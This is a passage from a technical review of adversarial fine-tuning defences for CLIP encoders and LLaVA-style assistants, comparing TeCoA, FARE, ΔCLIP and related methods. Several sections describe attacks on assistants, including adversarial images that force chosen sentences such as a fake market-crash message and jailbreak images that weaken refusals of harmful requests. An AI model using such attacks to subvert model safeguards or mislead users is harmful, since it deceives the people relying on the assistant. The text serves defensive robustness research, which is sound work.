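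$$L = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\, D\big(P_\theta(x') \,\|\, P_{\text{orig}}(x')\big) + \beta\, D\big(P_\theta(x') \,\|\, P_\theta(x)\big)$$

P is the list of class probabilities that a model gives an image, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The α term keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions on attacked images close to the original model's predictions on the same images. Although the original model fails when attacked directly, these images probably harm it less as fine-tuning proceeds, because PGD computes the attack against the fine-tuned weights, which move away from the original ones. The β term penalizes the fine-tuned model for changing its predictions when an image is attacked, whatever the correct label is.

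In the PMG-AFT paper, adding the α term to TeCoA mainly improved clean accuracy, raising the average from 47.0% to 58.3%, close to the original model's 60.0%. Robust accuracy rose only from 27.0% to 28.4%. Adding the β term as well raised robust accuracy to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%. The extra terms made each epoch take about 50% longer.

*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) introduces TGA-ZSR, which targets the model's attention instead of its answers. The method uses an attention map showing which parts of a picture most closely match the class sentence. An attack shifts this map, for example from the dog to the grass behind it, and the training pushes it back. The study trained only on TinyImageNet. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that the same set-up does worse when applied to ImageNet,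 so its settings may not carry over to larger training sets.

Two other methods change the text used in the training attacks. TeCoA's attacks work against one short template sentence per class, which describes very little of most pictures. "Dog" leaves out the colour, the pose, the ball and the garden, so the encoder isn't trained to protect those details. QT-AFT, the method in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, guides the attacks with fuller descriptions of the images. SAFT, from *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), is motivated by the same problem with the single template and also builds its attacks from richer text.

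AdvFLYP replaces the labelled dataset with images and captions from the web. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it as combining contrastive training on attacked images with guidance from the original CLIP on both the image vectors and the predictions. The contrastive part is close to CLIP's own training, except that the images are attacked. Every batch brings new captions, so the encoder has to keep its vectors in place for a wide range of text, not just 1,000 sentences. This addresses the fault that Schlarmann and colleagues identified in TeCoA. AdvFLYP's reported averages are 37.7% under AutoAttack at 1/255 and 55.8% on unaltered images.

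TRAG, the newest of these methods, comes from the 2026 paper that describes AdvFLYP. It limits how far each image's vector can drift during training, and the limit depends on how the original text encoder responds near that image.

### How much progress remains at equal budgets

PMG-AFT's paper reports that it beat TeCoA by 5.0 points under ten-step PGD at 1/255, by 7.6 points under AutoAttack, and by 8.7 points on unaltered images. Xing and colleagues trained both methods themselves and measured smaller leads of 2.2 points under PGD and 2.1 points on unaltered images. At 4/255, PMG-AFT kept 10.7% accuracy and TeCoA 10.0%. PMG-AFT still seems to be the better method, but its improvement on unaltered images may be much smaller than first reported.

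Better training settings alone can also improve TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained it on ViT-B/32 with the original budget of 1/255, but with ten PGD steps for two epochs instead of two steps for ten epochs. Both versions use 20 attack steps in total per training image. The new settings, which also included a different optimiser, raised ImageNet accuracy from 54.6% to 70.3% on unaltered images and from 35.8% to 53.2% at 1/255. On unseen datasets, clean accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.1%, while accuracy at 1/255 stayed at 38.2%. Comparing a new method with the 2022 version of TeCoA can wrongly credit the method with these gains. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* avoids this by using the improved settings for TeCoA in all its experiments.

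AdvFLYP keeps 37.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, more than double PMG-AFT's 17.9%, with almost the same clean accuracy. However, the TeCoA model that Mao and colleagues published in 2022 kept 38.2% at the same budget when Schlarmann and colleagues ran the first two attacks in AutoAttack on it. AdvFLYP beats the retrained TeCoA by 2.7 points on unaltered images and matches it under attack. These results come from separate studies, so small differences between them mean little, but they suggest that PMG-AFT's low score is due in large part to training on TinyImageNet, and that robustness on unseen datasets at 1/255 has barely changed since 2022. The main gain from later methods has been to recover some of the clean accuracy that TeCoA lost.

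## FARE: making the image encoder robust without labels

TeCoA damages unfamiliar classes because its loss compares attacked images with one fixed set of class sentences. Schlarmann and colleagues point out a second fault, which mainly affects assistants. The loss uses cosine similarity, which depends only on a vector's direction, so training could halve the length of one photo's vector and triple another's without changing the loss. Zero-shot classification would give the same answers, but assistants such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also use the length. Retraining the layer that connects the encoder to the language model could correct for the new lengths, but the team sees no easy way to protect classes outside the fixed set.

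FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) uses neither labels nor sentences. It trains the image encoder to give an attacked image the same vector that the original CLIP gives the unaltered image.

### Matching the original vectors

With φ for the encoder in training and φ_orig for a frozen copy of the original, the loss for an image x is

$$L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

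For each photo, the frozen copy of the original encoder computes a target vector from the unaltered image. Ten steps of PGD then search within the budget for the change that moves the trained encoder's vector furthest from this target, and the weight update moves the vector back toward it. The budget includes making no change at all, so a low loss means that ordinary photos also keep nearly their original vectors. In principle, a developer can then put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining anything else.

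FARE can train on any collection of photos, but Schlarmann and colleagues chose ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. They made two passes through its 1.28 million photos. The original CLIP training made 32 passes through 400 million images, or 12.8 billion in total. FARE processes 0.02% as many images, and the ten attack steps per photo bring its compute to the 0.2% mentioned earlier.

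FARE kept the vectors much closer to the originals than TeCoA did. On 500 ImageNet photos, fine-tuning with FARE at 4/255 moved the vectors of unaltered images by an average squared distance of 48, compared with 293 for TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, the distance was 82 for FARE, 335 for TeCoA and 904 for undefended CLIP.

FARE's loss covers only the summary vector that CLIP uses for classification, whereas LLaVA uses the patch vectors from the preceding layer. Including all the vectors in the loss took more memory and computation but did not improve the results. Stabilising the summary vector probably stabilises the patch vectors too, because the same layers produce both, but the loss does not guarantee this.

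### What the theorem guarantees

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that an encoder that keeps its vectors close to the originals also keeps CLIP's similarity scores. For any image x and any sentence t, with ψ for the text encoder,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{orig}}(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right) \|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2$$

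The proof is short. Write a for the original vector and b for the new one. The two cosines can differ by no more than the distance between a and b after scaling both to length one. That distance satisfies

$$\left\| \frac{a}{\|a\|} - \frac{b}{\|b\|} \right\| \le \frac{\big|\|a\| - \|b\|\big| + \|a - b\|}{\|a\|} \le \frac{2\,\|a - b\|}{\|a\|}$$

because the lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between them. Swapping a and b gives the other half of the bound.

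The theorem holds for every sentence, including descriptions of flowers or cars that played no part in training, whereas TeCoA has no such guarantee. But the bound is useful only when the vector moves very little. If a photo's similarity to the dog sentence exceeds its similarity to the cat sentence by 0.03, the label is certain to stay the same only if neither similarity changes by more than 0.015. The bound guarantees this only if the vector moves by at most 0.75% of its length.

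The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will get the distance that low, and the accuracy figures below show that it often didn't. The same inequality holds for an attacked image's vector, but using it to guarantee robustness would require knowing the largest distance any attack could cause. PGD finds a large distance, but not necessarily the largest, so the evidence for FARE's robustness is still that the attacks tried against it failed. The theorem also applies only to similarity scores, not to what a language model will write.

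### Classification accuracy

The table gives accuracy in per cent under the same two strong attacks used to test TeCoA. Figures in brackets are differences from TeCoA trained at the same budget.

| Encoder | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, unaltered | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 (−6.0) | 16.6 (−20.7) | 67.0 (+7.0) | 43.1 (−0.5) | 20.5 (−6.5) |
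| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 (−4.8) | 33.3 (−11.0) | 61.1 (+6.9) | 45.9 (+3.6) | 32.4 (+0.5) |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet's labels. On the other datasets, FARE's main advantage is on unaltered images, where the original CLIP scored 73.1%. FARE's half-point lead at 4/255 comes almost entirely from the tissue samples, on which it scores about 50% with or without an attack, the same as guessing. Without that dataset, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

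FARE trained at 4/255 scores 63.8% on unaltered photos of cars and 58.1% on flowers, compared with TeCoA's 37.9% and 38.4%. But on satellite photos it scores only 18.3%, below TeCoA's 22.5% and far below the original model's 62.6%. Preserving the vectors of ImageNet photos evidently does not preserve those of very different images.

On the 13 datasets, FARE trained at 4/255 classifies more images correctly than the original CLIP only if more than 27% of all images are attacked at 4/255. The threshold is 37% for TeCoA. It is 23% for FARE trained at 2/255, because that model's smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary images outweighs its weaker protection.

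Abad Rocamora and colleagues later applied FARE to larger encoders with a training budget of 2/255. The accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 on unaltered ImageNet photos fell only 0.4 points, to 76.8%, and was 48.4% under attack at 2/255. The larger ViT-g/14 did worse, at 73.8% and 41.8%, which the researchers think may be because it was trained with a smaller batch.

### Swapping the encoder inside LLaVA

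Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with FARE trained at 4/255 and left the connecting layer and language model unchanged. They attacked the whole assistant, computing gradients through the new encoder. As with TeCoA, the defence consists only of the new weights, so the attacker had full knowledge of it. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions and accuracy in per cent for questions.

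| Test | Original encoder, unaltered | FARE, unaltered | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 | 61.6 | 31.4 | 22.8 |
| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |
| TextVQA | 37.1 | 27.6 | 15.8 | 10.9 |
| Average | 76.2 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The average at 4/255 improved from 1.0 with the original encoder to 26.3, but an attacker can still remove about 60% of the assistant's score. The averages mix two kinds of score, and captioning influences them most because CIDEr can exceed 100.

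FARE trained at 2/255 averaged 71.1 on unaltered images and 20.1 under attack at 4/255. TeCoA trained at 4/255 averaged only 55.2 on unaltered images, and 24.0 under the same attack. One would expect this result if changes in vector length confuse the language model, although TeCoA also changes the vectors in other ways.

The researchers tested two other abilities on unaltered images. One test, POPE, measures hallucination by having the model answer whether a particular object is in the picture. LLaVA's F1 score, which combines the share of its "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects it finds, was 84.5 with the original encoder, 80.8 with FARE trained at 2/255 and 76.3 with FARE trained at 4/255. The paper's claim that FARE leads to less hallucination is true only in comparison with TeCoA, which scored 72.2 when trained at 4/255.

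On science questions that need some reasoning, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE trained at 4/255. Each question comes with a written explanation of the concept, so the language model may often be able to answer using little information from the picture. The small loss is therefore weak evidence that the encoder kept fine visual detail.

Transfer attacks largely stopped working with FARE. Photos altered to attack OpenFlamingo had cut LLaVA's CIDEr score to 25.5 with the old encoder, but with FARE the score was 108.8. However, the attacker in this test computed the images on the old encoder. FARE's weights are public, so anyone who knows that a product uses them can compute images on FARE instead.

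### Why exact sentences fail but wrong captions succeed

The team also ran its 10,000-iteration exact-sentence attack against the new encoders. The attack had never failed on undefended LLaVA. With FARE trained at 4/255, none of the 150 attempts succeeded at 2/255 or at 4/255. With FARE trained at 2/255, none succeeded at 2/255 and three succeeded at 4/255. Zero successes out of 150 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%, or somewhat more because many attempts shared a sentence.

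The paper's conclusion that stealthy attacks on users are no longer possible with FARE is too strong, since captions and answers got much worse under attacks with the same budgets. An attack can fail to force an exact sentence and still cause a wrong caption, which is much easier. If an attack gets each of ten tokens right 80% of the time, independently, it produces the whole sentence only 11% of the time, whereas changing one noun can be enough to make a caption wrong.

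FARE also limits how far the attacker can move the image's vector. The squared distances of 904 and 82 correspond to distances of about 30 and 9. The smaller region probably still contains many vectors that lead the language model to describe a different object or scene, but few or none that make it write a web address instead of a description.

An attack that fails to produce the attacker's chosen words can still make the model describe an image falsely, as one of the paper's sample captions shows. FARE-based LLaVA correctly describes an unaltered photo of a skier in a red jacket. The attacker tried to make it output "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing", but it wrote "A man is standing in front of a computer screen." The attack counts as a failure because the chosen words are missing, yet the user gets a completely false description that seems closer in theme to the attacker's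 message than to the photo. That might be enough for someone who wanted to misrepresent a picture, like the attackers of commercial assistants described earlier.

Other groups have since attacked FARE-based LLaVA while testing their own encoders. *Robust-LLaVA* repeated the exact-sentence attack with three sentences and 10,000 iterations. The attack never succeeded at 4/255 but succeeded in 9 of 75 cases (12%) at 8/255. *Double Visual Defense* also found that FARE-based LLaVA resisted targeted attacks at smaller budgets but was much more vulnerable at 16/255. The resistance therefore depends on the budget, and FARE was trained only up to 4/255.

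The untargeted results held up well when *Robust-LLaVA* repeated them with a similar sequence of attacks. FARE's COCO score was 35.1 at 4/255, a little below the original paper's 40.9, and 18.0 at 8/255. Both papers used general-purpose attacks, so an attack designed around FARE's weaknesses could still lower the scores.

Giving the assistant ordinary CLIP alongside a robust encoder can regain lost quality, but it can also make the assistant much easier to attack. When *Robust-LLaVA* added CLIP to its own robust encoder, the COCO score on unaltered images rose from 110.4 to 125.9, but the score under a fairly quick attack at 4/255 fell from 93.2 to 18.1. The attacker could concentrate on the weaker encoder.

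### Jailbreak images

Schlarmann and colleagues ran Qi and colleagues' jailbreak attack against LLaVA with each encoder. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests LLaVA answered under attack. The FARE encoder was again the version trained at 4/255.

| Image | Original encoder | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

With FARE, the attack made LLaVA answer only two or three more requests at 16/255 and 32/255, even though these budgets are four and eight times the training budget. At 64/255, LLaVA answered ten more. Six of those were in the category of attacks on identity groups, where it went from answering 3 of 11 requests to 9. Most of the 66 hateful sentences that the attack makes more probable are about such groups. For violence and crime, LLaVA answered 2 of 13 requests with FARE and 9 of 13 with the original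 encoder. With FARE, the image still made LLaVA produce content resembling those hateful sentences, but it no longer weakened refusals in general.

Making the encoder robust did not stop LLaVA from answering the 13 requests it had answered without any attack. Those answers come from gaps in its safety training, which changing the encoder doesn't fix.

The team warns that the test is preliminary and "might overestimate robustness", because jailbreak attacks are still improving. In later tests by Cui and colleagues, newer attacks broke a model on which Qi's 2023 method had almost entirely failed, so that method's low success rate against FARE is weak evidence that FARE would resist a better attack.

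*Robust-LLaVA* found that Qi's attack, at a budget of 128/255, produced toxic output for 503 of about 1,200 prompts with the original encoder and 299 with FARE. The same study tried HADES, which writes the harmful subject into the picture as text and adds a harmful generated image. HADES succeeded 62.4% of the time with the original encoder and 55.9% with FARE. This small effect is unsurprising because a robust encoder can still recognize text in images.

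### Changing the loss, or the encoder

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, argue that the squared distance in FARE's loss captures meaning poorly in spaces with many dimensions. They replace it with cosine similarity between the attacked and unaltered versions of the same image:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(\phi(x'), \overline{\phi(x)}\big) + \cos\big(\phi(x), \overline{\phi(x')}\big)\Big]$$

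The bar marks a vector that training treats as a constant in that term. Without this, the encoder might lower the loss by giving every image the same vector. Both vectors come from the encoder being trained, so nothing in the formula ties them to the original CLIP's vectors. The formula also ignores vector length, the fault Schlarmann's team found in TeCoA. If the encoder stays close to the original, it is because the training is brief.

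Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP outperforms FARE on both unaltered and attacked images. On COCO at 4/255, LLaVA scored 90.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE. Their attack was probably much weaker than the one in the FARE paper, where LLaVA scored 40.9 with FARE, and 3.1 with the undefended encoder rather than 13.5. Under the stronger attacks in *Robust-LLaVA*, Sim-CLIP scored 34.6 and FARE 35.1, and on unaltered images they scored 106.8 and 117.3. Sim-CLIP did better on some question sets and against exact-sentence attacks at 8/255, but worse against jailbreak images, so neither method is clearly more robust.

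A more recent method, DAFT, keeps FARE's loss and adds captions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, trained on COCO, where people have described every photo. With t⁺ for the photo's own caption and t⁻ for the most similar wrong caption in the batch, the loss for an attacked image is

$$\max\big(\cos(\phi(x'), \psi(t^-)) - \cos(\phi(x'), \psi(t^+)) + 0.2,\; 0\big) + 0.5\,\|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

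The caption term reaches zero once the right caption leads the wrong one by 0.2. With both methods trained on COCO, DAFT averaged 23.0% on 11 classification datasets at an attack budget of 4/255, and FARE averaged 21.6%. LLaVA's average caption score at that budget was 32.7 with DAFT and 30.6 with FARE. On unaltered images, DAFT was slightly worse than FARE at every task.

Most of DAFT's accuracy under attack comes from FARE's half of the loss. At 2/255, classification accuracy was 37.7% with that term alone, 33.7% with the caption term alone and 38.9% with both. The choice of training photos seems to matter more than the captions. The original FARE, trained on the much larger ImageNet, averages 31.0% at 4/255 on the same 11 datasets, 8 points above DAFT. The two teams may have prepared the images differently, but this gap is far larger than DAFT's gain over FARE trained on the same photos.

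CLIP's text encoder is vulnerable too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues extend FARE's idea to it with LEAF, which trains the encoder to give a sentence with one altered character the same vector as the original. Characters can't change by small amounts, as gradient attacks require, so the training attack uses trial and error. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position where the space changes the vector most, then tries 50 random characters there. The attack isn't allowed to create a new English word, because changing "cat" to "car" changes the meaning. Without that rule, the text encoder became more robust, but accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photos dropped to 65.5%.

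When CLIP sorted news articles by topic under a one-character attack, its accuracy was 44.5% with only the image encoder made robust and 63.2% with both encoders made robust. Adding the robust text encoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by about two points, with or without an image attack. LEAF is relevant to image search, image generation and zero-shot classification, but not to LLaVA, which doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. The researchers trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that alter the image and the text together.

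### Fog, blur and natural variation

Robust encoders perform worse than ordinary CLIP under many non-adversarial image changes. *Robust-LLaVA* corrupted COCO photos at five levels of severity and measured how much LLaVA's caption score fell between the mildest level and the worst. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Corruption | Fall with original encoder | Fall with FARE |
|---|---|---|
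| Low contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 33.9 | 55.7 |
| Snow | 13.6 | 50.2 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 |

Fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring pixel values, so an encoder that has learned to ignore small differences may miss the objects. This fits Xing and colleagues' view that adversarial fine-tuning works mainly by making the encoder less sensitive, although the study did not test this explanation. JPEG compression mostly removes fine detail, which a robust encoder relies on less.

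Jia and colleagues found a similar problem in their 2026 audit of 22 vision-language models, which included four FARE encoders and two TeCoA encoders. The audit tested classification, question answering, and marking out objects in a picture. The robust encoders did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. They averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photos of objects with a wrong name attached, such as on a sticker.

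These averages combine FARE with TeCoA, which loses more accuracy on unfamiliar images, so they may make FARE look weaker than it is. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, FARE trained at 4/255 lost 7.7 points on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and 2.9 on sketches, while TeCoA lost 13.6 and 5.4. FARE trained at 2/255 lost 2.4 points on renditions and none on sketches.

Jia and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture influenced each model's answer. The robust encoders' maps were smoother than ordinary CLIP's, but written words still shifted the maps away from the object. FARE's training changes each pixel value by at most 4/255, so the encoder never trains on anything like a sticker with the wrong name on it.

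## Adversarial training from the start, on web-scale data

TeCoA and FARE fine-tune CLIP on attacked images only briefly, after its main training. Both lose accuracy on images unlike ImageNet's and still misclassify most attacked images. These limits could come from the small scale of the fine-tuning or from adversarial training itself. One way to find out is to train on attacked images from the first batch, using the kind of web data CLIP originally learned from.

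### Attacked images in contrastive training

In *Double Visual Defense*, the team trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B, a collection of images and captions from the web. They mixed the original captions equally with synthetic ones. With x for a batch of images, y for their captions and L_con for CLIP's contrastive loss, training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L_{\text{con}}(x + \delta,\, y)$$

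At each step, PGD alters the images so that they fit the wrong captions in the batch, and the weight update trains the image encoder to match them to the right ones. The team trained the text encoder beforehand on unaltered data and kept it frozen, as TeCoA does, but here the captions change with every batch. The team also added a captioning loss, which had helped on both clean and attacked images in early trials.

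Attack steps are expensive, so most of the training used small images.

| Stage | Image width in pixels | Images processed | PGD steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

An image has 64 patches in the first stage and 576 in the last. The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Multiplying patches, passes per image and model size gives roughly 500 times the computation of FARE, or slightly more than the original training of CLIP ViT-L/14.

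### Classification with and without an attack

The team tested all the encoders with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack on 1,000 images per dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The averages cover 14 datasets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so they aren't comparable with the FARE paper's averages over 13 datasets.

| Encoder | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, 4/255 | 14 others, unaltered | 14 others, 4/255 |
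|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 76.6 | 0.0 | 73.2 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 23.8 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 55.4 | 22.9 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 70.9 | 54.2 |

On the other datasets, ΔCLIP is more than twice as accurate as FARE under attack and only 2.3 points less accurate than the original CLIP on unaltered images. It classifies more images correctly than the original CLIP if more than about 4% of images are attacked at 4/255. For FARE, the threshold on the same datasets is 44%.

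Some of ΔCLIP's advantage on clean images comes from its training data. It scores 91.7% on unaltered photos of cars, compared with 79.4% for the original CLIP, but an undefended OpenCLIP model trained on other web data scores 89.6%. Data may also explain why ΔCLIP falls furthest behind the original CLIP on ImageNet-A among the ImageNet variants. ΔCLIP scores 46.1% there and the original scores 77.5%, but the same OpenCLIP model scores only 46.5%. Ordinary data can't explain the results under attack, though. On attacked photos of cars, ΔCLIP scores 88.0% and FARE scores 12.7%.

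The extra scale did not help everywhere. On satellite photos, ΔCLIP classifies 37.8% correctly without an attack and 5.0% under attack, which is worse than the 10% expected from random guessing among the ten classes.

Size is unlikely to be the main reason for ΔCLIP's lead, although it is a ViT-H/14 with about twice as many parameters as the fine-tuned encoders and takes larger images. When Abad Rocamora's team applied FARE to a ViT-H/14, the model kept 48.4% accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255, while ΔCLIP keeps 60.0% at 4/255.

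### Training the assistant on attacked images

The same team built an assistant, ΔLLaVA, by training LLaVA in the usual way with ΔCLIP as its encoder. For a second version, Δ²LLaVA, they also attacked the images during instruction tuning. PGD alters each image to make the correct answer less probable, and the weight update then raises that answer's probability. LLaVA training normally freezes the encoder, but the team trained it at a twentieth of the usual learning rate. Training Δ²LLaVA at 8/255 took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs.

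The evaluation used the same sequence of attacks that Schlarmann's team had used on FARE, with gradients computed through the whole assistant. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions and percentage accuracy for VQAv2.

| Assistant | COCO, unaltered | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, unaltered | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
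| LLaVA with TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8 | 31.3 | 22.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

The first Δ²LLaVA describes photos attacked at 4/255 almost as well as FARE-based LLaVA describes clean ones. Most of that improvement comes from the encoder. Training the assistant on attacked images matters more at larger attack budgets, where it raises VQAv2 accuracy by up to 11 points but lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.

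Adversarial instruction tuning matters most when the attacker wants the model to output an exact sentence. The attack tested this with six target sentences on ten photos each, using 5,000 iterations at 16/255. It succeeded 65% of the time on LLaVA with FARE and 55% on ΔLLaVA, so a much better encoder barely helped. On Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255, it succeeded in only two or three of the 60 attempts (the paper's tables differ by one). But the captions for those images still averaged only 37 on CIDEr, which means many users would have got a wrong description.

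At 16/255, the images made to attack Δ²LLaVA also began to show parts of the attacker's sentence as visible text. This suggests that the attacker had to write the message into the picture, where a person might notice it.

Attacking the images during instruction tuning works only if the encoder is already robust. When the team tried it with ordinary CLIP, the model collapsed. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports a similar failure, in which training a CLIP-based LLaVA on attacked images cut its average caption score on unaltered photos from 100.3 to 54.8 and left it with a score of zero under a strong attack. A likely reason is that the attack leaves so little reliable information in CLIP's vectors that the language model learns to rely less on the picture.

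### Larger models or attacked images?

*Robust-LLaVA* joins a language model to two large image classifiers. Another group had trained the classifiers on attacked images, first using web-scale data with targets from CLIP's text encoder, and then using ImageNet. The larger classifier, a ViT-G with a billion parameters, gave LLaVA a COCO score of 76.6 at 4/255, compared with 35.1 for FARE. On unaltered photos, it scored 110.4, compared with 117.3 for FARE. Its accuracy on questions about text in the picture was only 24.3%, compared with 33.4% for FARE and 44.1% for ordinary CLIP.

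In the same study, more training on ordinary images improved captions but did not make them robust to attack. A ViT-L trained only on ordinary images, from a set larger than standard ImageNet, scored 106.5 for its captions of unaltered COCO photos and 6.7 under a single APGD attack at 4/255. A smaller ViT-B trained on attacked ImageNet images scored 77.3 on the unaltered photos and 53.5 under the same attack.

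Malik and colleagues then compared models of equal size. They used a ViT-L/14 trained on attacked web images and captions, with no ImageNet stage, and retrained FARE to take images of the same resolution. The table shows averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, under a sequence of attacks like the one in the FARE paper.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, unaltered | Questions, 8/255 |
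|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP ViT-L | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE ViT-L | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B, attacked ImageNet images only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| ViT-G, attacked web images, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| ViT-L, attacked web images only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

A model with the same architecture and resolution as FARE, given long adversarial training on web data, tripled FARE's caption score under attack and also did better on clean images. This is the best evidence that brief fine-tuning limited FARE's performance. Model size seems to matter much less. The ViT-L beat the much larger ViT-G, perhaps because the ImageNet stage had narrowed what the ViT-G could represent. A ViT-H trained without that stage averaged 44.2 on captions under attack, only 2.6 points more than the ViT-L.

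Malik and colleagues also conclude that pairing images with text matters more than the scale of image-only training. Their evidence is weak, because the image-only example is the ViT-B, which is smaller and saw far less data. A fair test would need a large encoder trained on attacked web images without captions.

Attacking the images during instruction tuning added little robustness to their ViT-L. The average caption score under attack rose from 41.6 to 43.5, and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%. Letting the encoder change during this stage lowered the caption score to 35.1. Δ²LLaVA also let the encoder change but still gained robustness, possibly because it slowed the encoder's learning so much.

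### What the jailbreak tests found

*Double Visual Defense* tested attacks that try to make the model output a chosen sentence, but it did not test jailbreak images. *Robust-LLaVA* tested jailbreak images made with Qi and colleagues' attack, paired them with about 1,200 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, and counted the toxic outputs.

| Budget | Original CLIP | FARE | Robust ViT-H | Robust ViT-G |
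|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 217 | 139 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 272 | 137 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 271 | 231 |

The middle row is labeled 128/255 in the paper's main text but 64/255 in its detailed appendix. The 503 and 299 toxic outputs reported above for 128/255 are therefore probably the results for a budget of 64/255. At 128/255, FARE did worse than ordinary CLIP, while both large encoders still reduced toxic output by at least half.

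The attack was probably far from the strongest possible, since on ordinary CLIP it produced fewer toxic outputs at 64/255 than at 16/255. The study also gives no count for unaltered images, so it is unclear how many of the 137 outputs with ViT-G the prompts would have produced without the attack. Malik and colleagues report that their encoders also reduced toxic output at every budget they tried, without training on jailbreaks.

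The gains were smaller against HADES, which shows the harmful subject openly in the image. HADES succeeded 48.1% of the time with ViT-G and 45.4% with ViT-H, compared with 55.9% with FARE. Part of this reduction may be because the large encoders read text poorly, since HADES relies partly on written words.

### How much more scale could achieve

ΔCLIP still loses about 15 points on ImageNet at 4/255, and ΔLLaVA loses almost half of its VQAv2 accuracy at 8/255. More adversarial training might close these gaps, or it might stop helping before they close.

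The most detailed evidence on this question comes from much smaller images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many classifiers on attacked images in the style of CIFAR-10, varying the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the quality of the images. They fitted the loss with

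$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where B and E depend on image quality. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but E remains. Their best model kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training. The fitted curve levels off near 90%, and getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is an average gain of less than two points for every tenfold increase in computation.

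People also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original class. Some of the gap between clean and robust accuracy may therefore be due to these images. The problem is probably smaller for ΔCLIP at 4/255, because the photos are larger and the attack budget is half the size, but none of these studies measured it.

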